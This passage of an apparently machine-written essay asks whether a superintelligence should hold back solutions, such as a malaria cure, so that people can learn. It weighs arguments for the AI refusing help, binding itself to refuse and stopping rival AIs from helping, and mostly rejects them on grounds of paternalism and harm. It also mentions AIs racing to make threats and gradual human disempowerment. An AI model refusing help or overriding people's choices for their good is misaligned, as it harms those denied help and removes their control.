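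A superintelligence could have gaps in its knowledge. Conitzer considers an AI that understands physics and neuroscience far better than people do but has no access to what it is like to be human. Such an AI might predict that a farmer will fail without appreciating how much succeeding would mean to her. People's chances of success may also depend on what they expect the AI to do. Malaria researchers who think it will release a cure next year may stop looking for one, and the AI would have to account for this when predicting whether they will succeed.

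The waiting rule for parents shows what better knowledge would change. In the model by Shachnai and colleagues, a parent should wait while p × G ≥ c, where p is the child's chance of success on the next attempt, G is how much more valuable that success is than taking over, and c is the loss from waiting for an attempt. In the earlier example, G was 4, c was 1, and the parent took over after three failures.

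A superintelligence that knew p wouldn't need to watch the child fail. It could decide at the start, because a failure would tell it nothing new. A child with a known chance p needs 1/p attempts on average, so waiting costs c/p in total. The helper should wait, for as long as it takes, if

G ≥ c/p.

In the example, it would wait for any child whose chance was at least 1 in 4 and take over immediately for the rest. The earlier rewards were 10 for the child's success and 6 for taking over. If children's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this helper gets an average of

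6 × ¼ + ∫ (10 − 1/p) dp, with p from ¼ to 1, which is 9 − ln 4, or about 7.61.

The parent who had to learn from failures got 7.17, and perfect knowledge would add only about 0.45 to that. A parent who always took over would get 6. Even the fully informed helper waits for three-quarters of the children, because the model includes what they learn in the value of their success.

### What people's own success is worth

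The table assumes that the AI knows p, the chance that scientists will find a cure in any given year. It gives c/p, where c is the harm from each year of waiting. Waiting is right only if it is worth at least c/p for scientists to find the cure themselves. For malaria, c is so large that the AI should not wait for almost any plausible value of p.

| Problem | Deaths for each year of delay | Yearly chance that people solve it | What their own success must be worth |
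|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria cure, far off | 600,000 | 5% | 12 million lives |
| Malaria cure, fairly close | 600,000 | 20% | 3 million lives |
| Malaria cure, nearly found | 600,000 | 50% | 1.2 million lives |
| Mathematical conjecture with no practical use | 0 | Any above zero | Anything above zero |

Few people would say that the satisfaction of finding the cure is worth more than a million lives. Doing the research themselves might also make scientists better at curing other diseases, but that extra skill would save lives only if people lost the superintelligence or it refused to help. Otherwise, it could cure those diseases too. The benefit of the extra skill therefore has to be multiplied by the chance of losing the superintelligence's help.

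Teaching scientists after the handover would also preserve much of what they could learn. Suppose that finding the cure themselves would give them skills worth a million lives, and that studying the AI's cure afterwards would give them 80% of those skills. Withholding the cure would then gain only the remaining 200,000 lives, which isn't enough to justify it even in the malaria row most favourable to withholding.

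The conjecture is different because nobody dies while mathematicians work on it. If waiting does no harm, any value in people solving it themselves is enough to justify leaving it to them. Two people could agree about how able mathematicians are and how long the proof would take them, yet disagree about whether to publish it. Someone who thinks only the answer matters would publish it today, while someone who shares the Fields medallists' concern for how students develop would wait, perhaps for decades.

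Most problems lie between the two, and the less harm a delay would do, the more the decision to help depends on how much people value doing something themselves. The hockey-gear experiments are evidence that such values affect what helpers do, but they don't show which values are right. An AI that could predict everything else would still need to decide how much weight to give them.

### A helper that can bind itself

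The Samaritan's dilemma arises because a caring helper can't credibly threaten to refuse help. Buchanan thought refusing took courage, which a machine may not need. Its designers could make it follow a rule when a human donor would give in.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes commitment mechanisms as ways for an agent to bind itself visibly and credibly to future actions. Its example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. An AI might do something similar by letting outsiders inspect its code, or by giving the decision to a simple program that it can't override.

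A driver in a game of chicken can show that he won't swerve by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. People may not be able to verify a superintelligence's commitment to withhold help, because it would be made in software they don't understand. Such a threat does no harm only if everyone believes it. A government that suspected a bluff might neglect its clinics to test it, and if the commitment was real, patients would die.

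Refusing to help also has little effect unless the helper is the only source of help, and there is some evidence of this from chatbots. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) reviews studies of AI tutors that hold back answers, and reports that half of 885 students switched off the guardrails when they could. In other studies, students used unrestricted chatbots against course rules, and pupils with a tutor that only asked questions went from doing the minimum to refusing to take part. The paper argues that tutors can avoid this by delaying help instead of denying it.

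A superintelligence that withheld solutions would have the same problem if people could ask another one. To make its refusal effective, it would have to stop its rivals from helping, which would take far more power over people than a parent or donor has. If several AIs could all make binding commitments, they might also race to make threats first. One of Kulveit's co-authors raises this possibility in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, using the example of AI diplomats trying to end an arms race.

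A superintelligence's binding promises may be more useful for guaranteeing help than for refusing it. The experiments with preschoolers and Kenyan villagers gave some early evidence that people take more risks when they can count on help. A superintelligence could encourage such risk-taking by promising to rescue people from disaster and always keeping that promise.

With the malaria pill, the AI would have little reason to threaten anyone, because a government that stops buying mosquito nets when nobody catches malaria has not become lazy. The AI could promise to supply the pill for as long as a country needs it and ask the country to take over more of the production as it gets richer, much as Gavi asks countries to pay more of the cost of their vaccines. If the AI could also tell whether a government was unable or just unwilling to pay, it could avoid cutting off a country for missing a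 target it never had the means to meet.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Critics of aid worry that a government with foreign money will answer to donors instead of its people. A superintelligence could cause a much worse version of this problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled these roles, governments would have less reason to care what citizens want. People could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power.

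*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes a similar comparison with countries that depend on oil revenue. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments spend a lot of oil money on their citizens but give them little political power. This suggests that people in a state funded by AI could be comfortable and still have almost no say in how it is governed. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the outcome may depend on the institutions a country has beforehand.

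The paper recommends that governments introduce the tax before they lose their incentive to look after people. The tax could fund incomes when wages disappear, but it would also make the state depend on AI companies for revenue, which is the situation the paper warns about. Kulveit and colleagues see a related problem with redistribution in general, because it makes people's welfare depend more on the state. A worker who loses her savings can rebuild them from her wages, but someone who lives entirely on government payments has nothing to fall back on if those payments stop.

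Research on aid gives these fears only limited support, since aid doesn't seem to have reduced tax collection by much on average. But few governments have ever got most of their money from donors, and even those that did still needed their people to work. So we can't infer much from the small effects of aid about what would happen if a government needed hardly anything from its citizens.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, replies to the argument. He points out that people would still own the capital, so the income from AI would go to them, and they could tax anything that AIs earned for themselves. He accepts that a small number of owners and officials could end up with power, but he doesn't see why they would lose power too if their AIs were truthful and did what they wanted. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power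 despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This is not very reassuring for most citizens. A farmer with no influence over her government is in much the same position whether an AI controls it or a few dozen people do. Davidson's reply matters more for deciding what to prevent, because it suggests spreading ownership and political power widely instead of keeping AI out of decisions. He thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is aligned and more competent than humans, and compares leaving them to humans with letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The comparison depends on the AI acting for the people it governs, and the dispute is partly about what would make it do so.

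Other critics doubt that people would let this happen. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked what would stop politicians from winning elections by promising to spend the wealth on hungry people instead of on AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual decline include the feedback that worsens the decline but leave out the resistance that could slow or reverse it. He expects serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most powerful systems exist.

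History supports Jedlička's point that people often resist new technology and change how societies use it. But strikes worked because employers needed the strikers, and many rulers gave way when soldiers refused to fire on crowds. If machines replaced both workers and soldiers, protest would lose much of its force. People are therefore better able to secure votes, ownership and legal rights while their work is still needed. Kulveit's co-author is unsure whether AI advisers could help them cooperate. He says it depends on whether cooperation problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at once.

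A government that needs workers has a selfish reason to fight malaria, because sick people produce less and pay less tax. If AI did the work, only elections or goodwill would keep the clinics open. The superintelligence could send pills straight to patients. This would save lives, but the patients would then depend on a supplier they couldn't vote out. Working through public clinics would keep responsibility with a government they might still be able to replace, and some evidence from African surveys suggests that this does less damage to people's willingness to pay tax. But if the clinics didn't work, patients would die who could have been saved by direct delivery.

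### Treating adults as children

Even if a superintelligence correctly judged what would make people more capable, it might have no right to impose it on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as an act or omission that interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent and only for their own good. Because the definition includes omissions, both withholding help and forcing it on someone can be paternalistic.

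Whether withholding the malaria cure would count depends on the first condition. A friend who won't write your essay hasn't interfered with your freedom. But the encyclopedia treats withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference. Patients seem to have a strong claim to know about a pill that would save their lives, especially when telling them would take the AI almost no effort. If the AI also blocked rivals from releasing the pill, it would obviously be interfering.

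John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who objects to paternalism toward a child has to explain why, whereas anyone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind has to justify doing so. The parental model applies the easier standard for children to everyone. Ellerman quotes Kant, who thought that a government that treated its subjects as a father treats his children, and decided for them what their happiness should be, would be "the worst conceivable despotism". An AI that decided which hardships were good for people would fit Kant's description, even if it gave them very little help.

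Supporters could reply that restricting people's choices now may give them more autonomy later. Mill used this kind of argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery, where it is persuasive because slavery ends a person's freedom almost completely. In most of the research on parents, donors and chatbots, getting help has much milder effects. The argument would be stronger if dependence on a superintelligence turned out to be severe and permanent, but nobody has evidence of that yet.

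Some AI researchers want to rule out this sort of judgment. *SIGMA* (2026) includes among its principles for a model's behaviour that withholding help because a person can't handle it is "both disrespectful and usually mistaken". A superintelligence that held back as a parent does would have nearly the opposite reason, since it would believe that people could handle the problem without help. This is more flattering, but it still puts the AI's judgment in place of theirs. Under the same principles, the model should explain the risks of a choice and then respect it. An AI could similarly warn a student that copying an answer will teach her nothing, and give her the answer if she still wants it.

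*Positive Alignment* (2026) is more open to AI that promotes people's long-term flourishing. It asks when such an AI may resist what someone says they want, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing, but answers neither question.

An AI could avoid much of the difficulty by getting people's consent before it withholds help. People already pay coaches to make them do hard things and enrol in courses that forbid them to look up the answers. A mathematician could ask the AI not to tell her whether anyone has proved the conjecture she is working on. The AI would then be following her request and wouldn't have to decide what was good for her. She might change her mind in a bad week, as the students who switched off their tutor's guardrails may have done. She could ask the AI in advance to wait a few days before answering if that happened,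 which would protect her plan but leave the final decision to her.

Consent works less well when many people share a problem. The mathematician can ask not to be shown the proof, but she can't make that choice for an engineer who needs it. Malaria researchers might prefer to find the cure themselves, but patients would die while they looked, and many of those patients are children too young to consent. A vote wouldn't solve this either if most voters lived in countries without malaria.

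*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes that, with individual patients, an AI should respect a competent person's informed refusal, even of life-saving help. In an emergency it should help first, because a patient who survives can still refuse further help. The paper would also give AI an invented religious worldview, but the rule makes sense without it. Under this rule, the AI would treat an unconscious malaria patient and offer the pill to everyone else, and an adult who understood the risks could turn it down.

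Mill also proposed a test for charity, which Ellerman quotes with approval. Help should give a person a better chance of succeeding through their own work, skill and prudence, without replacing those efforts. The malaria pill would replace the work of researchers looking for a cure, but a farmer would still do her own work, and could do more of it if she and her children were not ill.
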